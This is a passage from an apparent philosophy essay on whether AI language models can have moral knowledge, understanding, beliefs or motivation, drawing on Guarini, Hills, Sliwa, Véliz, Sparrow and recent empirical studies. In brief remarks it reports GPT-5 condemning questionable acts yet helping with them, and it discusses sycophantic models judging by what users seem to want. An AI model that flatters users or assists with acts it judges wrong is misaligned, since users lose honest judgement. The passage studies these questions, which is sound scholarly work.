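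Churchland makes a good case that people do not usually reach moral verdicts by consulting rules. But their verdicts could still follow a pattern, just as a cyclist keeps her balance in accordance with laws of mechanics she may never have heard of.

In 2013, the philosopher Marcello Guarini described an experiment that bears on Dancy's suggestion. He trained a neural network on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible, and tested it on 267 more. In every case, either Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, and further phrases gave details chosen from six motives and eight consequences. The network was tiny by today's standards, with eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It received each description one phrase at a time, so another 24 units served as a working memory. Training worked far better if the network had to classify each description as it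 came in, instead of only at the end.

Some of the cases were based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson imagines that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. In Guarini's training set, four cases of killing someone to escape such a burden were labelled impermissible, and four cases of letting someone die for the same purpose were labelled permissible. The network classified all 66 test cases, 33 of each kind, the same way as the training cases.

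Guarini also examined the network's hidden units, where cases that the network treats as similar produce similar patterns of activity. One case of killing to escape a burden produced a pattern closer to those of the permissible cases, although the network classed it as impermissible. The network had never been trained on bare cases such as "Jack kills Jill", but it classed this one as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and kept the escape from a burden, the answer was "permissible". He concluded that killing always pushed the network towards "impermissible" and escaping a burden always pushed it towards "permissible", though the strength of each push could vary.

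Guarini thinks moral reasons may work like this too. Planning, for instance, makes the killings in a bank robbery worse, but it might make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it within limits. On this view, context affects how much killing counts against an act, but killing never counts in an act's favour. This view falls between Dancy's and the view that every reason has a fixed weight.

The experiment shows that a network can learn moral verdicts in a way that Dancy's theory does not describe. It is weak evidence about morality itself, because Guarini chose both the phrases and the labels. If he had included features that count differently in different cases, as in the case of the stolen loan, a similar network could presumably have learned those too.

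People can sometimes state what a network has learned. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a network that predicted people's moral judgements better than a simpler model based on explicit principles. The researchers looked for problems where the network did better, and used them to write six new principles. With these, the simpler model reached 77.1% accuracy, almost as high as the network's. So the researchers could put at least part of the pattern in those judgements into words, though neither model predicted all of them.

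### What a model that used "cruel" correctly would show

Suppose that a general language model applies "cruel" correctly to a wide range of new cases, including the spinal tap and the party invitation. Even though the model has never felt sorry for anyone, its success would not necessarily refute McDowell, because the model may not be an outsider. It learned from text that insiders wrote, including their complaints, their apologies and their explanations of why a remark was cruel. As *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes, language is one of the main ways people pass on their morals.

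Models seem to have learned which moral words are favourable. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions of their own choosing, and several separated positive concepts from negative ones. This is only weak evidence that they understand the point of the concepts, because they could sort the words the same way by learning which ones usually appear in praise.

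A fairer test of McDowell's claim would use a model closer to the pure verdict predictor. Researchers could train it on descriptions without evaluative words, each labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", and then test it on quite different kinds of case. Success would be good evidence for a non-evaluative pattern, but failure might just be due to a lack of examples.

Even this test would be hard to carry out. Words like "teasing" and "sensitive" may already be partly evaluative. Removing them would not be enough, because insiders would still have chosen which details to mention.

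McDowell's defenders could also reply that a model that passed had become an insider during training. They might be right, but they would need evidence other than the model's success. If mastering "cruel" is enough to count as an insider, the claim that no outsider could master it is true by definition, and we would learn nothing about cruelty from it.

General language models may be more like Williams's observer. A single model can often say which jokes a devout believer would find blasphemous, and also why an atheist would see nothing wrong with them. It cannot consistently share both outlooks, so in at least one case it uses the concept correctly without accepting the values behind it. The same could be true when it uses "cruel".

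### Finding a pattern and having a reason

A model that never made a mistake about cruelty might still have missed what makes acts cruel. It might have found a pattern that only accompanies what makes them cruel, as God's approval accompanies goodness in Zangwill's religious example.

If the model does respond to the ground, for instance by condemning the nephew because he lied to his aunt for money, it meets the weaker version of the sceptic's requirement for primary moral knowledge. But it may still not treat the lie as a reason, as something that counts against what he did. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes the hidden units of his own network as organised by implicit reasons, but says that the network cannot by itself represent those reasons or offer them to anyone. Another process would have to do that, using what the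 network had learned.

People can also find a pattern without taking it as a reason. The atheist may pick out the blasphemous jokes by noticing that they mock God, which is what makes them blasphemous, and still see no reason not to tell them.

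## Moral understanding and the grasp of reasons

Many philosophers would say that a model lacks moral understanding, roughly a grasp of why acts are right or wrong, if it does not treat the nephew's lie as a reason against what he did. They disagree about what this grasp consists of, and so about how much of it a model would need for primary moral knowledge.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills explains the grasp as a set of abilities, which she listed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. On her account, people understand why the nephew did wrong only if they judge that he did wrong, judge that this is because he deceived his aunt for gain, and can do six things in suitable circumstances:

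1. follow somebody else's explanation of why he did wrong;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that he did wrong, or probably did, from the fact that he deceived her for gain;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from slightly different facts;
5. give the right explanation when told that he did wrong;
6. give the right explanation when told the verdict on the similar case.

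Hills thinks each ability is necessary for moral understanding. She suspects that all six together are enough, as long as the verdict is true and the explanation is correct.

Hills also thinks people can know why an act is wrong without these abilities. In a fuller version of Eleanor's story, her friend Mary tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her, and Hills accepts that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong. But if someone asks Eleanor about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, she cannot work out what to say.

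Suppose Ned's mother has told him that the nephew did wrong because he deceived his aunt for money, and Ned can repeat this explanation. Ned then hears about Martin, whose aunt has picked up a false rumour that he needs an operation, so she offers him her savings. Martin knows about the rumour, but he thanks her and spends the money on himself. Ned says that Martin did nothing wrong because he never told a lie. On Hills's account, Ned knows why the nephew did wrong but does not understand it, because he cannot apply the reason to a case as similar as Martin's.

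### Acting well for the right reasons

Moral understanding is useful because it helps people judge correctly when there is nobody to ask. Hills also thinks it matters for moral worth. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, his action lacks moral worth. Hills sees a virtuous person as a "moral compass" who responds directly to the reasons that make an act right.

People with poor moral judgement may do better to follow good advice than to rely on their own understanding. Hills compares them to people who would fail if they tried to have one glass of wine and stop, as a temperate person does.

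Julia Markovits objects that acting on testimony can have moral worth too. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, her word gives me a good reason to take it, and I can act well for that reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to explain what the doctor has that I lack. Sliwa (2016) proposes instead that a morally worthy action requires a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the action is right. The shopkeeper's action could then have moral worth even if he does not understand why it is right. But Huckleberry Finn helps a man escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, so his action apparently could not have moral worth. That is hard to accept if we admire him for helping.

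The dispute matters here because it gives one reason to care whether a model's knowledge is primary or derivative.

### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

Hills thinks moral understanding is different from moral knowledge, which makes her a non-reductionist. Reductionists think moral understanding consists of moral knowledge. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) argues that people understand why an act is wrong if they know enough about why it is wrong, and that how much is enough depends on the context. Mary has studied farming and knows how farmers keep and slaughter animals, while Eleanor knows only that this treatment is cruel. So Eleanor may have the same kind of mental state as Mary but know less.

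Sliwa measures how much people know by which possibilities they can tell apart. Ned can rule out that the nephew did wrong by being rude. He cannot tell whether the nephew did wrong by saying something false or by exploiting a false belief, which is the difference that matters in Martin's case.

Sliwa also distinguishes understanding a particular case from the capacity for moral understanding, which she describes as the ability to know right from wrong. One mistake about Martin does not show that Ned lacks this capacity, and he does not need to be good at explanations to have it. Someone may understand why sexual harassment is wrong, perhaps from having experienced it, without being able to put this into words.

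In *Moral understanding and knowledge*, Riaz (2014) defends the similar view that understanding why an act is wrong is knowing that it is wrong because of some fact. This understanding comes in degrees, because one person can know a fuller explanation than another. Ned knows that the nephew did wrong because he deceived his aunt, but he doesn't know why deceiving her made the act wrong. The reason might be that she gave up her savings because of a mistake the nephew was exploiting. If Ned knew that, he could see that Martin did much the same.

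Riaz thinks Hills asks for too much, and imagines Sara, who has little education but long experience of helping people with their problems. Sara's moral advice is nearly always good, but often all she can say is that something seems fishy. Experts in other fields can be like this. When the Getty Museum was about to buy a supposedly ancient Greek statue, the sculpture expert Evelyn Harrison sensed that something was wrong with it but could not say what. Ned has the explanation but not the judgement, and Sara seems to me much closer to moral understanding than he is. If so, the ability to judge new cases matters more for moral understanding than the ability to explain them.

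Reductionists still have to account for people who know many explanations but cannot see how they work. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, describes Peter, a student whose friend Emily tells him that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. She also explains how taking words can be theft even though nothing material is taken. Peter could believe all of this because he trusts Emily and still not see what plagiarism has to do with stealing. A patient can likewise accept a doctor's explanation of how acid reflux makes asthma worse without following it.

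Telling Peter one more fact about the connection may not help, because he could accept that fact on Emily's word too. In reply to a similar worry, Riaz says that grasping is a way of knowing, as seeing is, rather than a special mental state added to knowledge. This seems right, but it brings the two sides closer together, because both now have to distinguish someone who sees the connection from someone who has only heard about it.

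#### Lucky textbooks

Hills also argues that understanding is possible without knowledge. Suppose your school has received a batch of very inaccurate history books, and by chance you get the only accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you understand why he was evil but don't know why, since you could so easily have been given a different book.

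Sliwa replies that you have used your capacity for understanding, but that using it is not enough for success. Someone who looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is an apple in front of her is right if the box happens to contain one, but she does not see an apple. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil". Riaz asked some Urdu-speaking friends and relatives about a similar case, and none of them could make sense of understanding without knowledge. Riaz thinks we can read the textbook case as one in which you have both understanding and knowledge or as one in which you have neither, and that Hills switches between these readings halfway through.

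A model trained on good and bad books together may be in a similar position. If Hills is right, it could understand why Stalin was evil even if luck in its training kept it from knowing that he was. The reductionists' replies seem stronger, and on their view a model cannot make up for a lack of moral knowledge by being good at explanations.

### What a reason counts against

These accounts all concern understanding why a moral verdict is true. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) argues that people also need to understand how a consideration bears on what to do. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise the price far beyond what many patients can pay. He knows that this would be wrong, can explain why in his own words, and can judge similar cases correctly. He still concludes that he should do it, because he thinks he should do whatever makes the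 most money.

The ruthless manager seems to have made a mistake in his thinking as well as failing to care. Dishaw compares him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he should not raise the price but gives in to temptation. The ruthless manager does not reach that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that he understands perfectly well and just doesn't care.

Another possible reply is that the ruthless manager does not understand what "wrong" means, and so cannot understand why raising the price is wrong. Dishaw thinks this sets too high a standard for understanding. Noor, for example, believes that a man counts as a bachelor if he is unmarried or has not spoken to his wife for over a month. She is mistaken about what a bachelor is, but she can still understand why her selfish, irritable brother is one.

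Dishaw's account also allows people to understand something about a case they get wrong. Anna, a journalist, has to decide whether to tell her family that she is going somewhere dangerous. She decides to lie, and we can suppose this is a mistake. She cannot understand why lying is right, because it isn't, but she does see that its dishonesty counts against it and that her family's worry counts against telling them the truth.

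Ned understands the case less well than Anna because he does not see that the aunt's mistake is any reason not to take her money. If he had seen this but thought her free offer outweighed it, he would have reached the same wrong verdict on Martin with a better understanding of the case. So a wrong verdict on a close variant does not by itself show how much someone has failed to understand.

Models may fail in a similar way to the manager. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned some morally questionable acts but often helped with them when asked. The parallel is imperfect, since a model might reasonably help with acts it disapproves of if they are the user's own business.

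Dishaw presents this account as a supplement to the explanatory ones. That seems right, because Ned and the hedge fund manager fail in different ways.

### From being told to seeing why

Most people start out roughly where Ned is. A mother tells her small son not to take his sister's toy. Later she adds that the toy belongs to his sister, who will be upset, and he learns to repeat this. When he then takes a friend's toy, she has to explain that the same reason applies. After many such corrections he can judge new cases himself, and may point out that his mother has borrowed a neighbour's ladder without asking. He first learned from her that taking things is wrong, but he no longer believes it just because she said so, and his moral knowledge has changed from derivative to primary.

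Adults can make the same transition. Riaz takes an example from Jane Austen's *Emma*, in which Emma makes fun of the talkative Miss Bates in front of a large party. Mr Knightley tells her that this was badly done, because Miss Bates is poor, was once better off and has known Emma since Emma was a baby. Emma already knew these facts, but she learned from Mr Knightley how they counted against her joke.

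On Hills's account the change takes practice, because the six abilities are skills that one person can't simply pass on to another. On the reductionist accounts it can be more gradual, because someone who has been told one correct reason already knows a little about why the act is wrong. There may therefore be no sharp line between derivative and primary knowledge.

Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can itself be a source of understanding if the hearer contributes enough. He calls testimony cooperative when what the hearer already grasps plays a significant part in what she learns. For example, Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but she has never thought about her brother's pain. She hits him, and her mother says that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah can fit this into the reasons she already has,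 perhaps without deliberate reasoning, and so comes to understand why it is wrong to hit him. If she had no idea why hitting is wrong, she would have learned only another rule.

In Boyd's second example, Sascha thinks it is wrong to eat intelligent animals because their lives matter more than his pleasure. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't, because they are very clever. He learns a fact about cuttlefish from her testimony, but the moral reason was already his own.

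According to Boyd, Sarah's understanding still depends on her mother's testimony, and she would lose it if she stopped trusting her mother. Such dependence is plausible for Sascha, who needs his sister's word that cuttlefish are clever, but less so for Sarah. Once she has noticed that her brother cries for the same reason her sister does, she no longer needs to take her mother's word for anything.

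### Whether a model could do the same

Boyd's account suggests how a model might get from explanations to understanding. When a model reaches a text explaining that people can deceive by keeping quiet, it may already have learned a good deal about lies, trust and money in pretraining. The new text might then change how the model judges cases like Martin's, or only make it more likely to repeat that silence can deceive. Either change would make the text easier to predict, so we can't tell which happened just by knowing that the model learned from the text.

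If a user explains to a model why Martin did wrong, and the model then correctly judges someone else who deceived by staying silent, it has used the explanation much as Sarah used her mother's remark. The effect may not last because, as Semler (2025) points out in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a prompt can improve a model's answers in one session without improving the model itself.

Children begin with praise and scolding but later learn to reflect critically on moral principles. Semler doubts that models trained on patterns and feedback can do the same, and sees no sign that they can. Some of the evidence for this concerns models from 2023 and 2024 that struggled with long multiplication, chess and multi-step problems. Models now reason far better, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was. Semler's stronger point is that a model may give a moral reason in its answer without having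 treated it as a reason when producing the answer. Better reasoning does not rule this out, because a model could also become better at producing convincing explanations afterwards.

### Going through the list

A model's text output can provide evidence of all six of Hills's abilities, but some of that evidence is easier to produce from memory.

Agreeing with an explanation does not show that the model can follow it. A better test would be to tell the model that the nephew did wrong because his aunt was old, and see whether it objects. The mistake should be an unusual one, because the model might have memorised objections to common bad arguments.

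A model's ability to explain a moral judgment in its own words is the weakest evidence of moral understanding, because the training text is full of explanations of why it is wrong to lie for money, and language models are very good at rewording. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests that models' moral explanations may be a kind of "moral ventriloquism". A model can also often argue from several incompatible moral perspectives, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes, so it might explain just as fluently why the nephew did nothing wrong.

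Even a verdict predictor may be able to draw the verdict from the reason. With a familiar kind of fraud, it could do so using similar cases it has memorized.

**Judging a similar case.** Martin's case is a better test, because a model that has merely associated lying with "wrong" will probably miss it. But researchers need to know that the case is new. Semler points out that they often cannot check this because they lack access to the training text, and that a story with new names may still have a familiar structure.

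A model asked to explain a given verdict can guess the reason if the description includes only one discreditable thing. The test is harder if the nephew has also neglected his aunt for years and insulted her cooking.

**Explaining the verdict on a similar case.** Suppose Oliver really needs an operation and honestly says so, but threatens never to visit his aunt again unless she pays. A model that has memorised the usual explanation might output that he deceived her, when the right explanation is that he threatened her.

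A model could pass all these tests even if its explanations had no influence on its verdicts. Two clerks who never communicate could together do everything on Hills's list if one had learned to give verdicts on cases and the other had learned to explain them. It would be odd to say that the pair understand why the nephew did wrong, though the clerk who gives the verdicts might understand it in the way Sara does.

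This suggests that grasping a reason requires more than having the six abilities. A person's explanation should also describe what led them to the verdict. People do not always manage this either, since they often invent reasons afterwards. Semler replies that people can have the capacity to respond to moral reasons even if they sometimes fall short, and that we have good evidence that they have it. With a model, researchers have to find out whether the verdict and the explanation have the same source.

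On Hills's account, understanding why an act is wrong also requires judging that it is wrong, so a model that makes no judgements cannot understand why the nephew did wrong, however well it does on the list.

### Which account helps the sceptic most

The sceptical argument depends on what it takes to judge an act wrong for the reason that makes it wrong. If this requires moral understanding, the argument is strongest on Hills's account of it. A model that only predicts verdicts cannot follow or give explanations, so on her account it lacks moral understanding no matter how well it judges new cases.

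The argument is weakest on Sliwa's account, because someone can know right from wrong without being able to explain it. A verdict predictor that reliably responded to deceit for gain might then have some moral understanding, as Sara does. But Semler doubts Sliwa would say that something has moral understanding if it could not reason about morality at all. Riaz's account is a little more demanding. The predictor would have to know that the deceit made the act wrong, and it might respond to deceit without knowing this.

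Hills's account gives the sceptic less help against a general language model, because such a model can follow and give explanations. Adding Dishaw's requirement would strengthen the sceptic's case. Under that requirement, a model could explain why a fraud was wrong and judge every variant correctly, but still lack part of moral understanding if it did not treat the fraud's wrongness as a reason to refuse to help with it.

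## Whether a model has moral beliefs, concepts or feelings

If knowledge requires belief, a model that makes no moral judgements would lack all moral knowledge, not just moral understanding. Some philosophers also require a genuine concept of wrongness, a motive to act on moral verdicts, a capacity to feel pain, or a life that gives the speaker's words some weight. Some of these requirements apply to all moral knowledge, but a model that failed only the others would still have derivative moral knowledge.

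### Believing a verdict

Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which people who believe something are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. If Ruth believes that the nephew swindled his aunt, and wants to keep her own money, she will not lend him any. A model with the same belief might advise a user not to lend him money, and object if someone called him honest. But Stalnaker explains belief partly in terms of desire, so the model would also need desires, or at least goals that guide its actions as desires would.

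Some dispositionalists think belief involves dispositions to feel as well as to act. On their view, believing that the nephew did wrong might include a tendency to feel indignant when he gets away with it, and a model without feelings would lack that tendency.

Representationalists think that a belief is an internal state that stands for something and helps to guide what the believer does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether such states partly drive a model's behaviour, or whether memorisation and randomised table look-up explain all of it. If look-up explains everything, the model has no more beliefs about the nephew than a look-up table has. The distinct patterns that Reblitz-Richardson found for different kinds of wrong are some evidence that look-up doesn't explain everything, but on the representationalist view a pattern could be a belief only if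 it helped to produce the model's answers.

Interpretationists care less about what is inside a system. They think it has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

*AI Wellbeing* concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow beliefs and desires in "language agents" (systems that use a language model to plan and act). In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler reaches the opposite conclusion about the AI systems of January 2025, on both the representationalist and the interpretationist view. For interpretationists, the answer depends on how coherently a system behaves, which researchers can measure.

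### How coherent a believer has to be

Fierro and colleagues' strictest definition of belief requires complete consistency. They tested it on Llama-3, a small model from 2024. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. The last two imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model did not believe that platypuses are mammals.

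Many people would fail the same test. Someone may think that it is always wrong to deceive others for gain, that poker players who bluff do this, and that bluffing is fine. We would normally conclude that this person has overlooked an exception, not that they have no beliefs about deceit.

Consistency is only one of the things that Fierro and colleagues considered. The table gives their five definitions of knowledge, what each requires of a model, and how the people they surveyed reacted. (The survey question on the first definition left out the requirement of consistency.)

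| Knowledge is | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Confidence in a true claim and in whatever follows from it, with no contradictory beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Confidence in a true claim, reached in a partly interpretable way | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that we cannot define in other terms | The claim is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
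| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | Confidence in a true claim, caused only by an aim at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Probably being right about the claim and about relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The virtue-based definition, the most popular among the philosophers, would be hard for a sycophantic model to meet. Even if the model condemned the nephew, it might do so because the user seemed to want this, not because it was aiming at the truth.

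When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups thought such models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Few objected to non-human knowledge in general, so most of the philosophers' doubts seem to be about language models in particular. But the survey is from 2024, and models have become much more capable since then.

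In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers are coherent enough for an observer to predict them from a belief. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts. In three, they asked how likely something was, such as a certain player being the werewolf. In the other 13, they asked for a decision that depended on it. If the model has a degree of belief, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers reasonably well.

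Some of the decisions were bets. Suppose that a bet wins *r* points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if not. On average it pays to accept when

*rz* > 1 − *z*, or equivalently *z* > 1/(*r* + 1).

If *r* is 2, the model should accept when its degree of belief is above one third. Other prompts posed the same problem by telling the model to act if the probability was above one third, or by telling it that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. The model should act in all three versions if it is 60% confident and in none if it is 20% confident.

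The most capable models came close to this. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models were less predictable, and many were more reluctant to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. So Semler's conclusion may have been reasonable for many earlier models, but on an interpretationist view it now looks doubtful for the best ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

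They also asked whether a belief belongs to a model as a whole or to a single run of it. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So two runs of one model can have different beliefs about the same case. If this happens with a difficult moral question, a run that reaches the right verdict may not know that it is right, because it could easily have reached the wrong one.

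None of these cases was moral, but a moral version would be easy to design. Researchers could ask a model how likely it is that the nephew did wrong, whether he owes his aunt an apology, and whether to help him write to another relative. If one number predicted all the answers, interpretationists would have good reason to think that the model believed something, but the belief might be that most people would call his conduct wrong.

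### "Wrong" in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words as if putting them in inverted commas. An exchange student living with a strict family might warn a friend that it is wrong to whistle on Sundays, meaning only that the family calls it wrong.

If a model always uses "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong", it lacks even derivative moral knowledge, because it never moves, as Eleanor did, from "my friend says it is wrong" to "it is wrong".

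A verdict predictor seems especially likely to be in this position, because its training rewards it only for matching people's verdicts. But this training alone does not establish that it is. Models learn every word, including "mammal", from how people use it, and we would not normally conclude that "platypuses are mammals" is a claim about what people call mammals. Children also learn "wrong" by hearing what people call wrong.

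One test for the inverted commas use is to ask whether everybody could be mistaken. "Everyone calls this fine, but it is wrong" is a contradiction if "wrong" means "what people call wrong". General language models can explain how a whole society might be wrong about slavery. This is some evidence that they use the word in the ordinary way, but it is not very strong, because a model might mean only that people today call slavery wrong, or it might be repeating what reformers wrote.

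Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models already have moral concepts because morality is a social construction. On their theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means to people and everything that means fairness to them. A model can learn these connections from text. They imagine a model that does not treat helping a friend spread fake news as wrong, and suggest that we might take this as evidence of a moral outlook in society instead of correcting it straight away. If they are right about what morality is, there may be little difference between knowing what people call wrong and knowing what is wrong. But it would then be hard to explain how most people in a society can be morally mistaken, as they are when they favour discrimination against Roma.

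In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler treats having a concept as roughly the ability to use it appropriately and accurately. For morality, this plausibly includes being able to tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Semler accepts that language models can learn to do this from statistical patterns. But the exchange student could also learn which of the family's rules the family regards as moral. So a model could use moral words accurately and still use them only in the inverted-commas sense, to report what others regard as moral. Hare thought a sincere moral judgement involves more than this.

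### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

According to Hare, people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something accept an instruction to do it, and will act on it if they can. Many philosophers defend a weaker view, motivational internalism, that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. If someone calls fraud wrong but has no inclination to avoid it, internalists can reply that this person means only that other people call it wrong.

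Psychopaths may be a real example. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) describes them as able to discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is right and wrong, but without any moral conviction of their own. On an internalist view, they may not be making moral judgements. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) suggests that they might instead understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose not to act on them or lack the motivation to do so. A psychopath who cheats his aunt might then know that this is wrong. His being unmoved fits both descriptions, so it doesn't show which is right.

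Externalists, who reject internalism, also have more ordinary examples. A woman with severe depression may judge that she ought to visit a sick friend but no longer feel any inclination to go. Internalists often respond that moral judgements motivate people only in so far as they are rational or psychologically healthy. This answers the objection but makes internalism hard to apply to a model, because it is unclear what psychological health would be for a model.

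Lazar seems to side with the externalists when he distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He thinks someone can be very good at working out the right action but disinclined to take it.

A model that only predicts verdicts can't be motivated to act on them, because it can do nothing else. A general language model can refuse a request or warn a user, although GPT-5 often helped with acts that it had condemned. A model's verdict on the nephew is a poor test of motivation because the fraud is in the past and he, not the model, committed it. A better test would be whether a model that condemns him also refuses to help someone who wants to commit the same kind of fraud.

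If internalism is correct, a model without any moral motivation makes no moral judgements, and so has no moral knowledge of either kind. If externalism is correct, a lack of motivation does not by itself rule out moral knowledge, so the model might know that fraud is wrong, and why, and still help with it.

Véliz thinks that models cannot have moral motivation because they cannot feel. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move us to act morally without sentiments. She regards engineers' talk of an AI system's "drives" as a figure of speech. Semler replies that we can define desires by their role in producing action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any special feeling of wanting it. Semler also argues that people sometimes help others because it is right and not for the pleasure of helping, so a system that felt nothing might still desire that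 others do well.

### Whether a model has to feel pain

Véliz's main argument concerns understanding. She compares algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary creatures that behave just as we do but feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being that is not sentient has never felt pain or pleasure.
2. Nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it.
3. Moral understanding requires understanding what it means to inflict pain.
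4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. So algorithms have no moral understanding.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove premise 4, just as she cannot prove that rocks lack feelings. She thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes that algorithms have feelings.

She also argues that algorithms cannot respond to reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, she says, the person's aching arms are only part of the robot's instructions, not a reason for it to help. Nobody, she adds, can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This claim about persuasion was more plausible in 2021 than it is now. Lazar describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to find people who wanted help getting around unjust rules. Claude was reluctant and explained why, but Lazar answered its concerns. Reasons can clearly change what a model does, though this does not show that Claude cared about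 anyone.

One objection to premise 2 is that people understand many wrongs they have never suffered. Semler points out that someone who has never been a refugee can still see why it matters morally that another person is one. We can also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we cannot imagine what being an octopus is like.

Véliz has already allowed for such cases. She thinks a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because some experience of pain is enough. Semler's examples all involve people who have felt some kind of pain, so they do not show that a being that had never felt anything could understand why hurting people is wrong.

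Semler's better reply is that we can also think about pain from the outside. A being that had never felt pain could know what causes it, how it affects people's behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler asks why this would not be enough for moral understanding, and what a single experience of pain would add. But Semler concedes that the case is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

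How much the missing experience matters probably depends on the act. If a man tortures a cat, this is wrong largely because of how it feels to the cat, so a model that does not know what pain is like may not fully understand why it is wrong. But the nephew's aunt might never find out that he lied, and might die happy, believing she had saved his life. He would still have wronged her by deceiving her for gain, and it is much less clear that anyone needs to have felt pain to understand that.

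So a model without sentience would lack at most primary moral knowledge, and perhaps only about acts that are wrong because of how they feel. It could still learn from reliable people that torturing cats is wrong, if it can have beliefs without feelings. Semler thinks even people can have such beliefs, since believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything.

### Whether a model needs a life of its own

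Robert Sparrow has a different objection, which he takes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. If they do not, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

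Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow thinks this is because a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that an arithmetic problem does not. Anyone could do Brian's sums for him, but if Adam later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision and not for his app's advice.

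Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. The same thought can be profound when a wise person expresses it and banal on a tea towel. The way some people have lived gives weight to their words, while others could say the same words glibly. A machine has no such life behind it, and Sparrow doubts that we could ever make sense of its feeling remorse. He concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and that its advice is at most like the advice in a book.

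This may be a good reason for Adam not to leave the decision to an app, but it is not a good reason to deny that the app knows anything. Sparrow thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and he allows that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory to someone else. Moral authority also seems different from moral knowledge. A small boy with very little life experience may still know that his mother should have asked before borrowing a ladder, and why.

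Sparrow could answer that the boy's case is easy. He thinks that in hard cases, being shallow or sentimental is itself a way of getting a moral question wrong, not just a cause of wrong answers. If so, a model without a life of its own might be unable to fully understand a dilemma like Adam's. It would then lack some primary moral knowledge, but could still have primary knowledge that the nephew did wrong and derivative knowledge of much else.

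### Whether competent models refute sentimentalism

Sentimentalists think moral judgement rests on emotion. Lazar asks whether a morally competent model without feelings would be a counterexample to their view. He thinks current models are probably already better at moral reasoning than the average person, so the question is no longer just hypothetical.

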